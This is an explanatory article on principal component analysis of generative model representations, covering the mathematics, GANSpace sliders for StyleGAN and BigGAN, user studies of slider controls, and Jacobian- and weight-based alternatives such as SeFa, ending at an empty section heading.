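# Principal component analysis of learned representations: which directions change a model's output, and what the components mean

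## Principal component analysis and the networks it is applied to

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered from greatest variance to least. Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, found these directions by fitting lines and planes to a cloud of points, and Harold Hotelling found the same directions in 1933 by maximising variance. According to Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, the method was impractical for all but very small datasets until electronic computers became common decades later.

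Researchers now apply PCA to the internal vectors of generative models, which produce images or text. They run the model many times, record one internal vector on each run, and compute the principal components of the recorded vectors. They then shift a single vector slightly along one component and run the rest of the model from there to see how the output changes. A series of outputs from such steps along one direction is called a traversal. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) turned components into sliders for image generators in this way. With language models, the usual aim is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal vectors to change the text it generates.

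Principal component analysis is appealing partly because it finds directions without needing labelled data. A person then looks at some outputs and gives the directions names, such as "age", "smile" or "formality".

### Where the vectors come from

A generator is a network, or a chain of networks, that turns a vector, called the latent code, into an output such as an image. An activation is the vector of values that one layer of a network produces for one input. In a chain, an activation of one network may also be the latent code of the next.

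Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the simplest case. During training, a generator produces images, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. After training, only the generator is needed. It takes a random vector $z$ and returns an image $G(z)$. In StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for generating faces, a small eight-layer network $M$ first converts $z$ into another vector, $w = M(z)$, which controls every layer of the network that draws the image. Most PCA on StyleGAN is done in the 512-dimensional space of $w$ vectors, called $W$.

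A diffusion model starts from an array of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. At each step, the same network takes the current noisy array, usually with a text prompt, and estimates what to remove. The model has no single obvious latent code. The starting noise is one candidate. Many systems also run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, also called "latent", which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The denoising network has activations at every step, so running PCA on these activations requires choosing a step as well as a layer.

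A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position; it has no latent code in the GAN sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer, in which each layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. The vector at a given depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream. No operation in it singles out individual coordinates, which is a good reason to look for directions instead of inspecting coordinates one at a time. Barez and colleagues trace this idea, which predates the transformer, to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and followed their path as the network read a sentence word by word.

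### Computing the components

Suppose the recorded vectors are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ coordinates. The first step is to centre them, which means subtracting their mean $\bar{x}$ from each. Write $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ for the centred vectors. Now pick any direction $v$ of unit length. The coordinate of point $i$ along it is the dot product $v^\top \tilde{x}_i$, and the variance of these coordinates over the whole set is

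$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v^\top \tilde{x}_i)^2 = v^\top C v, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_i^\top .$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each original coordinate, and the entries off the diagonal record how pairs of coordinates vary together. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This changes every variance by the same factor and leaves the directions alone.)

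PCA looks for the unit vector $v$ that makes $v^\top C v$ as large as possible. The condition on length matters, because without it one could raise the variance for ever by making $v$ longer. Adding the condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$C v = \lambda v ,$$

so $v$ must be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a direction that $C$ stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ shows that the variance along $v$ is $\lambda$ itself. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the next component one repeats the search among directions at right angles to the one already found, and the answer is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. A covariance matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix always has a full set of $d$ mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, so the search never gets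 stuck.

Each eigenvector $v_k$ is a principal component, and the coordinate $v_k^\top \tilde{x}_i$ is the score of point $i$ on it. Usage varies. Jolliffe and Cadima keep the name "principal component" for the column of scores and find it confusing when others give it to the eigenvector. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives it to the eigenvector, which is the more convenient choice when the point is to move along the thing. The explained variance of a component is its share of the total,

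$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} ,$$

and the sum underneath equals the sum of the variances of the original coordinates.

In practice software often skips the covariance matrix. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$ and take its singular value decomposition, $\tilde{X} = U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. Then

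$$C = \frac{1}{n}\tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X} = V \, \frac{S^2}{n} \, V^\top .$$

The columns of $V$ are the components, the eigenvalues are $s_k^2/n$, and the scores are the columns of $US$. A centred set of $n$ vectors has variance along at most $n-1$ orthogonal directions, so a hundred prompts can yield at most 99 components, even if the layer has several thousand coordinates.

When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two eigenvectors within their plane is equally valid, so the pair a program returns is arbitrary. The input vectors $z$ of a GAN are the extreme case. Designers draw them from a distribution with the same spread in every direction, so the distribution's eigenvalues are all equal and PCA on a sample finds only random variation in that sample. In StyleGAN, a trained network determines the distribution of the vectors $w$, and its eigenvalues differ.

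### Four points, by hand

Take four points in the plane: (5, 5), (19, 3), (27, 9) and (29, 23). Their mean is (20, 10). Subtracting it gives the centred points in the table below, and from those the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 89 & 48 \\ 48 & 61 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 150\lambda + 3125 = 0$, so they are 125 and 25. For $\lambda = 125$, the equation $Cv = \lambda v$ requires the second entry of $v$ to be three quarters of the first, which gives the unit vector $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The other component, $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, is perpendicular to $v_1$.

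| Point | Centred | Score on $v_1$ | Score on $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (−15, −5) | −15 | 5 |
| (19, 3) | (−1, −7) | −5 | −5 |
| (27, 9) | (7, −1) | 5 | −5 |
| (29, 23) | (9, 13) | 15 | 5 |

The variance of the scores is 125 on $v_1$ and 25 on $v_2$. These add up to 150, which is also the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, 89 and 61. So $v_1$ has an explained variance of 125/150, about 83 per cent, and $v_2$ has the other 17 per cent.

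If we discard the scores on $v_2$ and rebuild each point from the mean and its score on $v_1$ alone, (5, 5) becomes (8, 1) and (29, 23) becomes (32, 19). Each of the four points moves exactly 5 units, so the total squared error is 100. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate and filling in the average for the vertical one gives an error of 244. The line at 45 degrees, which looks like a decent fit by eye, gives an error of 108.

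### What the calculation guarantees

For any number $q$, the first $q$ components span the $q$-dimensional subspace through the mean that reconstructs the data with the least total squared error. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that these best subspaces are nested, so adding the next component to the best $q$-dimensional subspace gives the best one of dimension $q+1$. The components are orthogonal and ordered from highest to lowest variance, and the scores on any two of them are uncorrelated.

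Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. In the table, the correlation between the two columns of scores is zero, yet a point's score on $v_1$ determines its score on $v_2$, which is 5 when the first is 15 or −15, and −5 otherwise. PCA removes linear relations between scores but can leave nonlinear ones. Its reconstruction is also the best only among flat subspaces. Shlens gives the example of a rider on a Ferris wheel. One angle fixes the rider's position, but the track is a circle, and no straight line comes close to it.

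The sign of a component is arbitrary. If $v$ solves $Cv = \lambda v$, so does $-v$, and two programs can return opposite signs from the same data. If moving a slider up along a component makes a face look older with one program, it might make the face look younger with another. The components depend on the scale of the coordinates, because multiplying one coordinate by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred.

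PCA does not use the model's outputs. If two image generators had the same distribution of vectors $w$ but entirely different networks for turning $w$ into pixels, PCA on $W$ would return the same components for both. The components depend only on the mean and covariance of the vectors, so datasets with very different shapes can share them. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, show three datasets with identical principal components: a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in two dimensions), a mixture of several such clouds, and a single line that traces the outline of a dinosaur. The components describe the Gaussian cloud well but capture almost nothing about the dinosaur.

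People who use PCA to find structure assume that directions of large variance are the important ones. Shlens lists this among the method's assumptions and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect.

### Names for directions

Outside machine learning, people often name a component by looking at its entries. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variance. All nine of its entries have the same sign, so it orders the teeth from small to large, and they call it overall size. The second accounts for 16.7 per cent and contrasts the three length measurements with the six height and width measurements. They call it an aspect of shape.

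A principal component can be interpreted by reading its entries when each coordinate of the data already has a known meaning. The coordinates of a StyleGAN code or a residual stream have no meaning known in advance, so people instead move along the component and look at what the model produces.

Researchers hope a direction will correspond to a semantic factor, a property of outputs that people can name and vary separately, such as head rotation or hair colour in a portrait, or the tense of a sentence. A direction is entangled when it changes two or more semantic factors at once, as when turning the head also changes the hair. Whether a direction counts as entangled depends on which factors people choose to distinguish. A direction that adds wrinkles and greys the hair is entangled for someone who wants to control the two separately, but it may suit someone who wants to control "age". A direction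 can also match no factor that anyone has named. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description.

### Four claims about a component

Someone who calls a component "the age direction" of a model, or "important", could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

People who make a claim about a component might mean only that the recorded vectors vary a lot along it. The eigenvalue is enough to establish this for the given sample and coordinates. It is also the claim that people most easily overstate. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training networks. As a measure of interpretability, it reports how much variance the top two components of a late layer hold and how many components it takes to reach 90 per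 cent. These numbers measure how concentrated the activations are, but I would not call that interpretability without some evidence that a person can make sense of the directions.

A claim that a component matters might mean that moving along it changes the output a lot. To support that claim, one has to shift vectors along the component, run the model with the shifted vectors, and measure how far the outputs move. The result depends on the size of the step and on how distance is measured, since a change to thousands of pixels may be barely visible while a slight change around the mouth can turn a smile into a frown.

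The claim that the component matches one nameable factor is stronger, and it needs more evidence than a striking traversal from one starting image. The named property has to change in the same way from many different starting points. Researchers also have to check that other properties stay the same, including ones they would not expect from the name.

Finally, they might mean that the model uses the direction in its ordinary work. For an image generator whose output depends entirely on the code, this is nearly the same as saying that the direction changes the output over the codes that actually occur. In a language model, a hard push along a direction may alter the text only because it drives the activations somewhere they never normally go, so it is poor evidence of what the direction does in normal use. A more direct test is to remove the direction, for instance by setting every activation's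 score on the component to its average, and see whether some behaviour gets worse. Barez and colleagues define a feature as the structure inside a model that corresponds to a concept, and they require both that its activation predict the concept and that it have a causal part in how the model expresses it, neither of which an eigenvalue can show.

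## Turning components of latent codes into image controls

Researchers applied PCA to photographs of faces decades before GANs existed. In 1987 Sirovich and Kirby did this by treating each photograph as a long vector of pixel values, and in 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland used the component scores to recognise people. Each component has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a ghostly face, called an eigenface. The leading eigenfaces mostly capture lighting, which helps little in telling people apart, so designers of recognition systems usually discard the first three. Eigenfaces also make poor editing controls, because adding one to a photograph brightens or darkens the same pixels by the same amounts whoever is in the picture, which cannot produce changes such as turning the head.

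A network that generates the image from a code doesn't have this limit, since a straight step in the code can move a nose across the picture. The simplest such network is the decoder half of an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. In *Real time faces generator using TensorflowJs*, an undated hobby project, an autoencoder learned to rebuild over 13,000 faces from 90 numbers each. The project turned 27 principal components of those numbers into sliders on a web page.

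### From a StyleGAN code to a slider

Härkönen and colleagues did the same for large GANs that other people had already trained. For StyleGAN their method has four steps:

1. Draw many random vectors $z$ and pass each through the mapping network to get $w = M(z)$.
2. Run PCA on the vectors $w$ and put the components in the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Take the code $w$ of the image to edit and compute $w' = w + Vx$. The vector $x$ has one entry per component, and every entry is zero until someone moves a slider.
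4. Feed $w'$ to the network that draws the image.

They used a million samples, which took about two minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer.

The sliders in Härkönen and colleagues' software are marked in standard deviations, so one notch moves a code further along a leading component than along a late one. In the example with four points, where the variances were 125 and 25, one notch would move a point 11.2 units along $v_1$ and 5 units along $v_2$. The researchers found that the first ten or so components work well between −2 and 2, and that images become unrealistic beyond that. Later components can be moved much further. A slider for face roundness, built on the 38th component, could run from −20 to 20 when they also pulled the codes towards the mean, to 0.7 of their original distance. This common trick, known as truncation, trades variety for image quality.

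The scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions without heavy tails, so even a million random codes would contain no score close to twenty standard deviations from the mean. The roundness slider is useful to an artist and shows what the generator draws when someone pushes this component, but it isn't evidence that the component accounts for much of the variation among the faces the generator ordinarily produces.

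### The detour for BigGAN

BigGAN, a GAN that draws an image of a requested class such as "husky" or "lighthouse", has no mapping network, so its only code is $z$, and PCA on $z$ returns arbitrary axes. Härkönen and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the activations of the first linear layer, the first place in the network where some directions vary more than others. They found the controls from later layers less useful.

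A component of these activations is still awkward as a control, because BigGAN also feeds $z$ directly into its later layers. Changing the first layer's activations alone would leave those other inputs as they were. So the method finds, for each component, a matching direction in $z$. Write $y_j$ for the activation that the code $z_j$ produces, $\mu$ for the mean activation, and $x_j^k = v_k^\top (y_j - \mu)$ for the score on component $k$. With a fresh sample of codes, one solves the least-squares problem

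$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \left\| u\, x_j^k - z_j \right\|^2 , \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_j x_j^k z_j}{\sum_j (x_j^k)^2} .$$

The direction $u_k$ is a weighted sum of random codes. Codes that score high on the component get positive weights, and codes that score low get negative weights. Edits take the form $z' = z + Ux$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions $u_k$. The whole computation took about an hour and a half for the 512-pixel version of BigGAN.

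The algebra is worth following one step further, since the layer in question is linear. Suppose it computes $y = Az + b$ and the codes have unit variance in every direction. The covariance of the activations is then $AA^\top$, and with enough samples the regression gives

$$u_k = \frac{A^\top v_k}{\lambda_k} ,$$

a vector of length $1/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The weights $A$ settle everything here, and the sampling only estimates what one could have computed from them. (SeFa, another method from 2020, does read its directions straight from a generator's weights.) A slider step of one standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, moves $z$ by exactly one unit whichever component it belongs to. In StyleGAN's $W$ the leading components get longer steps.

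Härkönen and colleagues also found that BigGAN's components for one class were identical to those for another in the cases they tested. BigGAN's architecture may partly explain this. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes BigGAN as concatenating the code with a vector that represents the class. If a linear layer receives the concatenated vector, fixing the class adds the same constant to every activation, and PCA subtracts that constant along with the mean, so the components must be the same for every class. Their similar effects across classes don't follow from this, because the rest of the network could have used the same activations differently for each class. The seventh component zoomed in or out for every class the researchers tried, but some later ones changed meaning. For example, a direction that made the picture bluer suggested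 winter for some classes and night for others.

### What the leading components change

In every model they explored, Härkönen and colleagues saw large changes of layout and viewpoint only in about the first 20 components. Later components changed appearance, background and detail but not layout. In the StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, which contains 70,000 face photographs, the geometric changes were head rotations and appeared in the first three components. No component shifted the face sideways, because the faces in the training photographs were all aligned. Components can only capture variation that the generator learned from its training images.

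To see how many components matter for the look of a face, they drew random codes and kept only the scores on the first $K$ components:

$$w \leftarrow V_K V_K^\top (w - \mu) + \mu .$$

When no components are kept ($K = 0$), every code collapses to the mean and produces the same face. With $K = 100$, nearly all the overall details of each face return, and the other 412 components make small but noticeable adjustments to shape and tone. The first 100 components hold 85 per cent of the variance, the first 200 hold 92.5 per cent and the first 400 hold 98.5 per cent. By comparison, 100 directions chosen at random from the 512 would hold about 20 per cent on average.

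They also checked whether the scores depend on one another in ways that PCA can't remove. They estimated the mutual information between pairs of components, which measures in bits how much one score reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. It never exceeded 0.3 bits, while a single score, sorted into a thousand bins, carried between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. The codes also didn't form clusters, as one might have expected for a property like wearing glasses. In StyleGAN2, a person can therefore move one slider without making its combination with any other single slider statistically unusual, but the sliders' effects on the picture may still not be independent.

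The best-known experiment in the paper uses a model that generates images of cats. Härkönen and colleagues started from one code, held its first eight principal component scores fixed and drew the other 504 at random. The cats kept roughly the same pose and camera angle while their fur and background changed. When they randomised the first eight scores and fixed the rest, the pose and camera angle changed while the cat's appearance stayed about the same. When they repeated both tests with a random set of axes, fixing eight coordinates left almost everything free to change, and randomising eight changed almost nothing.

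The comparison with random directions is weak evidence, because eight random directions out of 512 hold only about 1.6 per cent of the variance on average. Randomising them should change the image very little, whatever they mean. The first eight principal components hold more variance by construction, so comparing sets of directions with equal variance would have been a harder test. The split between pose and appearance is more interesting, because variance alone doesn't predict it. The supplement repeats the test for cars, ducks, bedrooms and faces, with five or ten coordinates where it gives a number. For faces the split was less clean, and the first few components often changed the person's identity as well. The paper gives no measurement of how far pose or appearance changed, so readers have to judge every case by eye.

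### Applying a component to some layers only

Many components change several things at once. In the StyleGAN2 face model, moving along the second component turns the head and also shifts apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues could often pull such changes apart by using the way StyleGAN receives its code. Every layer of the network that draws the image gets its own copy of $w$. Ordinarily the copies are equal, but nothing forces them to be. A layer-wise edit moves the copies for a chosen range of layers and leaves the others alone:

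$$w_i' = \begin{cases} w + x_k v_k & \text{if layer } i \text{ is in the range,} \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Applying the second component to only the first three layers still turned the head, but changed gender and identity much less. Early layers in StyleGAN mostly set the coarse arrangement of the picture, and later ones set the colours and textures, so choosing a range of layers roughly selects the kind of change. The fifth component changes lighting together with age and hairstyle, but restricting it to the sixth layer onwards left mainly the change in lighting. Restricting later components to certain layers gave some narrow controls, including one for hair colour and another for the height of the hair above the forehead.

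BigGAN has no such mechanism, but its later layers receive $z$ directly, so a user can change each layer's input separately. This worked well enough to control clouds, foliage and time of day. Härkönen and colleagues found BigGAN's inputs subjectively more entangled than StyleGAN's, and suggested that one reason was that BigGAN was not trained with different codes at different layers.

The effect of a principal component of $W$ depends on which layers it is applied to. The clean head rotation comes from applying the component to only the three layers. Applied to all layers, which is how the generator normally uses its codes, the same component still mixes rotation with gender. The name given to a component can also depend on the layers. In the same face model, Härkönen and colleagues describe the first component as a relatively clean gender control when it acts on all layers, and label it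 "makeup" when it acts on the ninth layer alone.

### The choices that remain with a person

Sampling the codes, computing the components and running the regression are automatic. A person makes almost all the later decisions, starting with which components to keep and which layers each should act on. The face model has 18 layer inputs, which allow 171 contiguous ranges. With 512 components, that makes 87,552 possible edits, not counting the choice of slider limits. The person then moves the slider on a few images, decides how far it can go before the image breaks down, and names the edit. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface for this work and describe the naming as an optional, one-time effort.

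This affects how to read their comparison with supervised methods, which learn a direction for a property chosen in advance, for example from images labelled as smiling or not. They set some of their edits beside supervised ones for zoom, shift, pose, gender, smile and glasses. Several pairs look very similar. Some of the PCA edits were more entangled than the supervised ones (one also removed a microphone and some hair), some were less, and in a few cases both were badly entangled. The comparison was qualitative, and they had picked the matching PCA edits by hand with their own software.

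For "smile", the paper uses the 45th component at a single layer in one face model and the 15th component in another. Someone who looked only at the components with the largest eigenvalues would have missed both. The comparison supports the claim that a person who knows what a smile edit should look like can often find a decent one among the components, but it doesn't give a success rate or count the edits that were tried and rejected. The paper argues for PCA mainly on the grounds that it makes browsing easy, and that browsing turns up controls nobody thought to look for. Its examples seem to support this.

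### How many sliders people can use

Browsing is practical only if people can use the controls. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) tested this with 138 participants recruited online. Participants had to turn a starting face into a target face using 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 sliders, which were attached to the leading components of the StyleGAN2 face model in order of variance. The software made each target by moving the starting code a random amount along those same components, so an exact match was always possible. Every participant did the seven tasks twice, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrip" sliders, which show five small previews along the track.

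Each extra slider raised the number of slider movements by an estimated 19 per cent and the number of switches between sliders by 27 per cent, and added about 22 seconds to the task. The percentages come from a model in which increases compound, but for plain sliders, Dang and colleagues read the raw counts as closer to a constant number of extra movements per slider. As sliders were added, accuracy fell and participants rated the individual sliders as harder to interpret. The previews reduced the number of movements but did not make people measurably faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

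The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because participants always went from few sliders to many. Dang and colleagues point out that practice would have made the later tasks easier, but tiredness would have made them harder, and the study can't separate the two. The behaviour they logged is in some ways more informative than the totals. With plain sliders, people tended to start at the top and work down, trying each one to see what it did. When asked for improvements, 35 per cent of the 78 people who answered wanted labels.

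These participants used raw components, without the restriction to particular layers that had made many of Härkönen and colleagues' edits tidy. Dang and colleagues call their limit conservative because controls selected and named beforehand would probably have been easier to use. But the task was easier than real editing in another respect, since a user who wants a particular nose has no guarantee that the first ten components can produce it.

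Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed that guarantee in *LatentGandr*. They had 15 students reproduce random images of wild animals, first with sliders for eight global components and then with a new interface. In the new interface, users pick a neighbourhood of similar codes and then move along components computed from that neighbourhood alone. These local components follow a curved cloud of codes more closely, and six of them reconstructed the codes with less error than eight global ones. However, participants were about equally accurate with both tools, and they needed more time and more actions with the new one. Several complained that single sliders changed multiple features or that different sliders had overlapping effects.

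### Where such controls are still in use

In 2026, six years after GANSpace, Li and colleagues still treated global PCA on StyleGAN2 as the baseline to outperform. *DragGANSpace* (2025) applies PCA to the separate codes that StyleGAN's layers can receive, so that an optimiser has fewer numbers to adjust during an edit. *Lesson 5*, part of an online course, has students run PCA on the codes of a face autoencoder and explore the components with sliders. Researchers still use GANs with small datasets, which De Mitri and colleagues connect with manufacturing and healthcare, where images of rare faults or conditions are hard to collect.

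Most new work on image editing, however, starts from text-to-image diffusion models, whose latent spaces Li and colleagues consider generally less interpretable than those of GANs. One response, SliderSpace, computes components from the images a diffusion model generates. Another is to find a part of the system that does have a compact code. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) used encoders that turn a photograph of a person into a set of vectors, called identity tokens, which the diffusion model Flux uses to draw that person in new scenes. They encoded the FFHQ photographs, ran PCA on the tokens and moved along the components, much as Härkönen and colleagues had done in $W$.

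Components computed from all the tokens together changed apparent age smoothly, but again they often altered several parts of the face at once. Components of a single token made more local changes, but most were too weak to be useful. The best results came from a group of tokens chosen for one part of the face. To find the tokens for the lips, Garibi and colleagues pasted lips from another photograph onto a face, encoded both versions, and noted which tokens changed most, repeating this for about five pairs. PCA on those tokens then gave a control for lip colour, and the same procedure for the eyes gave a control for how wide they open. As with StyleGAN's layers, a person had to choose which part of the representation to work on, and the experimenters named each control after the change they saw when they moved along its direction.

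## Why a direction of large variance may have little effect on the output

A slider on a leading component moves a code a long way, but how much the picture changes also depends on the direction's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes per unit step along it. PCA on the codes measures a direction's latent variance, which is the variance of the codes along it. A direction's realised influence is how much the output varies because of that direction over the codes that occur.

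Suppose a toy generator has three independent latent coordinates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a single output, $0.2a + b + 2c$. The multipliers 0.2, 1 and 2 are the gains. Because the coordinates are independent, the output's variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its gain.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Latent variance | Gain | Squared gain | Realised influence |
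|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| $b$ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The coordinates rank $a > b > c$ by latent variance, $c > b > a$ by sensitivity, and $b > c > a$ by realised influence. PCA on these codes would put $a$ first, with 78 per cent of the latent variance, although $a$ accounts for only 10 per cent of the output variance. Ranking by sensitivity would put $c$ first. It changes the output ten times as fast as $a$ does, but it varies so little that it has less than half the influence of $b$.

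Latent variance and sensitivity also depend on the units. If we measure each coordinate in its own standard deviations, all three variances become 1 and the gains become 0.6, 1.5 and 1, but the realised influences don't change. On sliders marked in standard deviations, like GANSpace's, one notch of $a$ would change the output by 0.6 and one notch of $b$ by 1.5, although the slider for $a$ would still come first in the list.

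### From gains to a Jacobian

A real generator has hundreds of latent coordinates and may have millions of pixel values, and it isn't linear. Close to a particular code $z_0$, though, it behaves almost linearly:

$$G(z_0 + \delta) \approx G(z_0) + J\delta .$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how each output value responds to a small change in each latent coordinate. Write $S$ for the covariance matrix of the codes. The change $J\delta$ then has covariance $E[J\delta\delta^\top J^\top]$, so

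$$\text{output covariance} \approx J S J^\top .$$

If $v_k$ are the principal components of the codes and $\lambda_k$ their variances, the total variance of the output is approximately

$$\operatorname{tr}(J S J^\top) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, \| J v_k \|^2 .$$

Each term is a latent variance times a squared sensitivity, as in the table. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses the same sum with a network's weights in place of latent coordinates, to estimate which weights matter most to the network's output. PCA on the codes gives the variance $\lambda_k$ but not the squared sensitivity $\|Jv_k\|^2$. In the earlier four-point example, the component $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ held 83 per cent of the variance, but moving any distance along it would not change the output of a generator that computes $-0.6x + 0.8y$.

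The opposite extreme is an isotropic code, one with the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, such as the input $z$ of most GANs. Then $S = s^2 I$, and PCA on the code can't rank the directions. A unit direction $v$ contributes $s^2\|Jv\|^2$ to the output variance, so the contributions differ only because of the Jacobian. The unit direction that makes $\|Jv\|$ largest is the Jacobian's leading right singular vector. The other right singular vectors follow as in PCA, with $J^\top J$ in place of the covariance matrix. They are all eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, and the eigenvalues are the squared sensitivities.

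The formula also applies to PCA on a layer's activations. If $J$ describes the steps from an isotropic code up to that layer, the activations have covariance $s^2 JJ^\top$, and their leading components are the directions in which changes to the code move the activations most. These components reflect only the network's computation up to that layer, not how later layers use the activations.

When the code isn't isotropic, one can combine its covariance matrix with the covariance matrix of the output's gradients with respect to the code. Engineers who simplify simulations of physical systems face a similar problem, since a variable that fluctuates widely may hardly affect the quantity they want to predict. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) addresses this by using both the covariance of the states and the covariance of the gradients to choose coordinates.

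### Following the Jacobian from one image

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, used the Jacobian's singular vectors to edit generated images. They compute the leading eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ at one code, take a small step along the $k$th, and repeat at the new code. They flip the eigenvector's sign whenever it would make the path double back. The path is usually curved. In a GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, the leading path changed the camera angle smoothly and preserved the contents of the room. In a GAN trained on celebrity faces, each path tended to change one or two attributes at a time.

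The rank of an eigenvector did not determine which attribute it changed. From four different starting faces, the leading path changed head angle, gender, hair length and hair colour. In a GAN trained on simple white shapes, a single path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged it again and began to rotate it.

The method assumes that $G$ is smooth enough for small steps to have predictable effects and that every pixel counts equally. It also doesn't guarantee that different directions change different attributes of the image. Two right singular vectors produce changes $Jv_1$ and $Jv_2$ that are orthogonal in pixel space, but these changes can both make someone's hair darker.

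Ramesh and colleagues also trained new GANs with a penalty that pushes the leading singular vectors towards the coordinate axes, so that a user could move one coordinate instead of following a curve. On the simple shapes, these GANs scored 92 out of 100 on a test of whether a classifier can tell which known property of the shape has changed. PCA scored 85, and the β-VAE, a different kind of generator, scored 99. On faces, some attributes were spread over several coordinates. In one model, coordinates 1 to 3 all changed how dark the hair was, and coordinates 4 to 6 all changed the smile. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to incomplete alignment.

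### Reading directions from the weights

Computing Jacobians takes time, and the result changes from one code to the next. SeFa, the method in Shen and Zhou's *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), avoids both problems by using only the first step of the generator. In most GANs this step is linear, $y = Az + b$, so a step of length $\alpha$ along $n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$ for every code. SeFa finds the unit directions that maximize $\|An\|^2$, which are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues. The calculation needs no samples and takes less than a second. In StyleGAN, where every layer receives the code through its own linear map, SeFa stacks the weights of the chosen layers into a single matrix $A$.

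SeFa assumes that a large change after the first step becomes a large change in the image, but later layers could shrink a large change or enlarge a small one. SeFa also ignores how the codes are distributed. This doesn't matter when the code is isotropic, but in StyleGAN's space $W$ the variance differs between directions. SeFa ranks directions in $W$ by how much a step of fixed size changes the layers' inputs, while GANSpace ranks them by latent variance.

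For BigGAN, GANSpace and SeFa should give nearly the same directions, because with a linear first layer GANSpace's direction $u_k = A^\top v_k / \lambda_k$ is an eigenvector of $A^\top A$. Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argue more broadly that SeFa is roughly PCA on the rows of the weight matrix, apart from the subtraction of the mean, and that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA typically give almost identical results if GANSpace has enough samples. That agreement can't hold in general for $W$, because GANSpace computes its components there from the spread of the vectors $w$, without using $A$.

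The two methods can also differ in practice. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) compares GANSpace's directions with the singular vectors of the first weights, which SeFa also uses. It measures the change in the image with LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations of an image-recognition network and designed to match human judgements of similarity. After a step of 3 along each of the first 50 directions, the average change was 0.054 for the singular vectors and 0.033 for GANSpace. GANSpace's directions in $z$ were not orthogonal in this comparison. They would have been if the layer were linear, the code isotropic and the samples unlimited, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

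Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 SeFa directions in several models. When they used the weights of the first two layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 produced an obvious change, depending on the model, and the annotators found about the same number meaningful. In a separate comparison on StyleGAN faces, users judged that SeFa changed a given attribute more adequately than GANSpace in 59 per cent of cases. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) compares the top ten directions from each method and reports that, with both methods, edits to gender, age or glasses also changed things like the background or the position of the face. SeFa's directions depended on the choice of layers, so the comparison used the range that had given the most diverse and meaningful ones. The paper proposes a competing method, but GANSpace's inventors had found the same problem themselves.

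SeFa failed to find a good direction for glasses in a GAN trained on celebrity faces. Shen and Zhou used an automatic attribute predictor to check what each direction changed, and their best direction for glasses was the one they used for gender. It raised the predictor's gender score by 0.55 and its glasses score by 0.09. A direction learned from labelled examples raised the glasses score by 0.24, though it also raised the gender score by 0.37. Shen and Zhou explain that the presence of glasses is not a large variation, so SeFa, which finds directions of large variation, misses it.

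### Sensitivity of the finished picture

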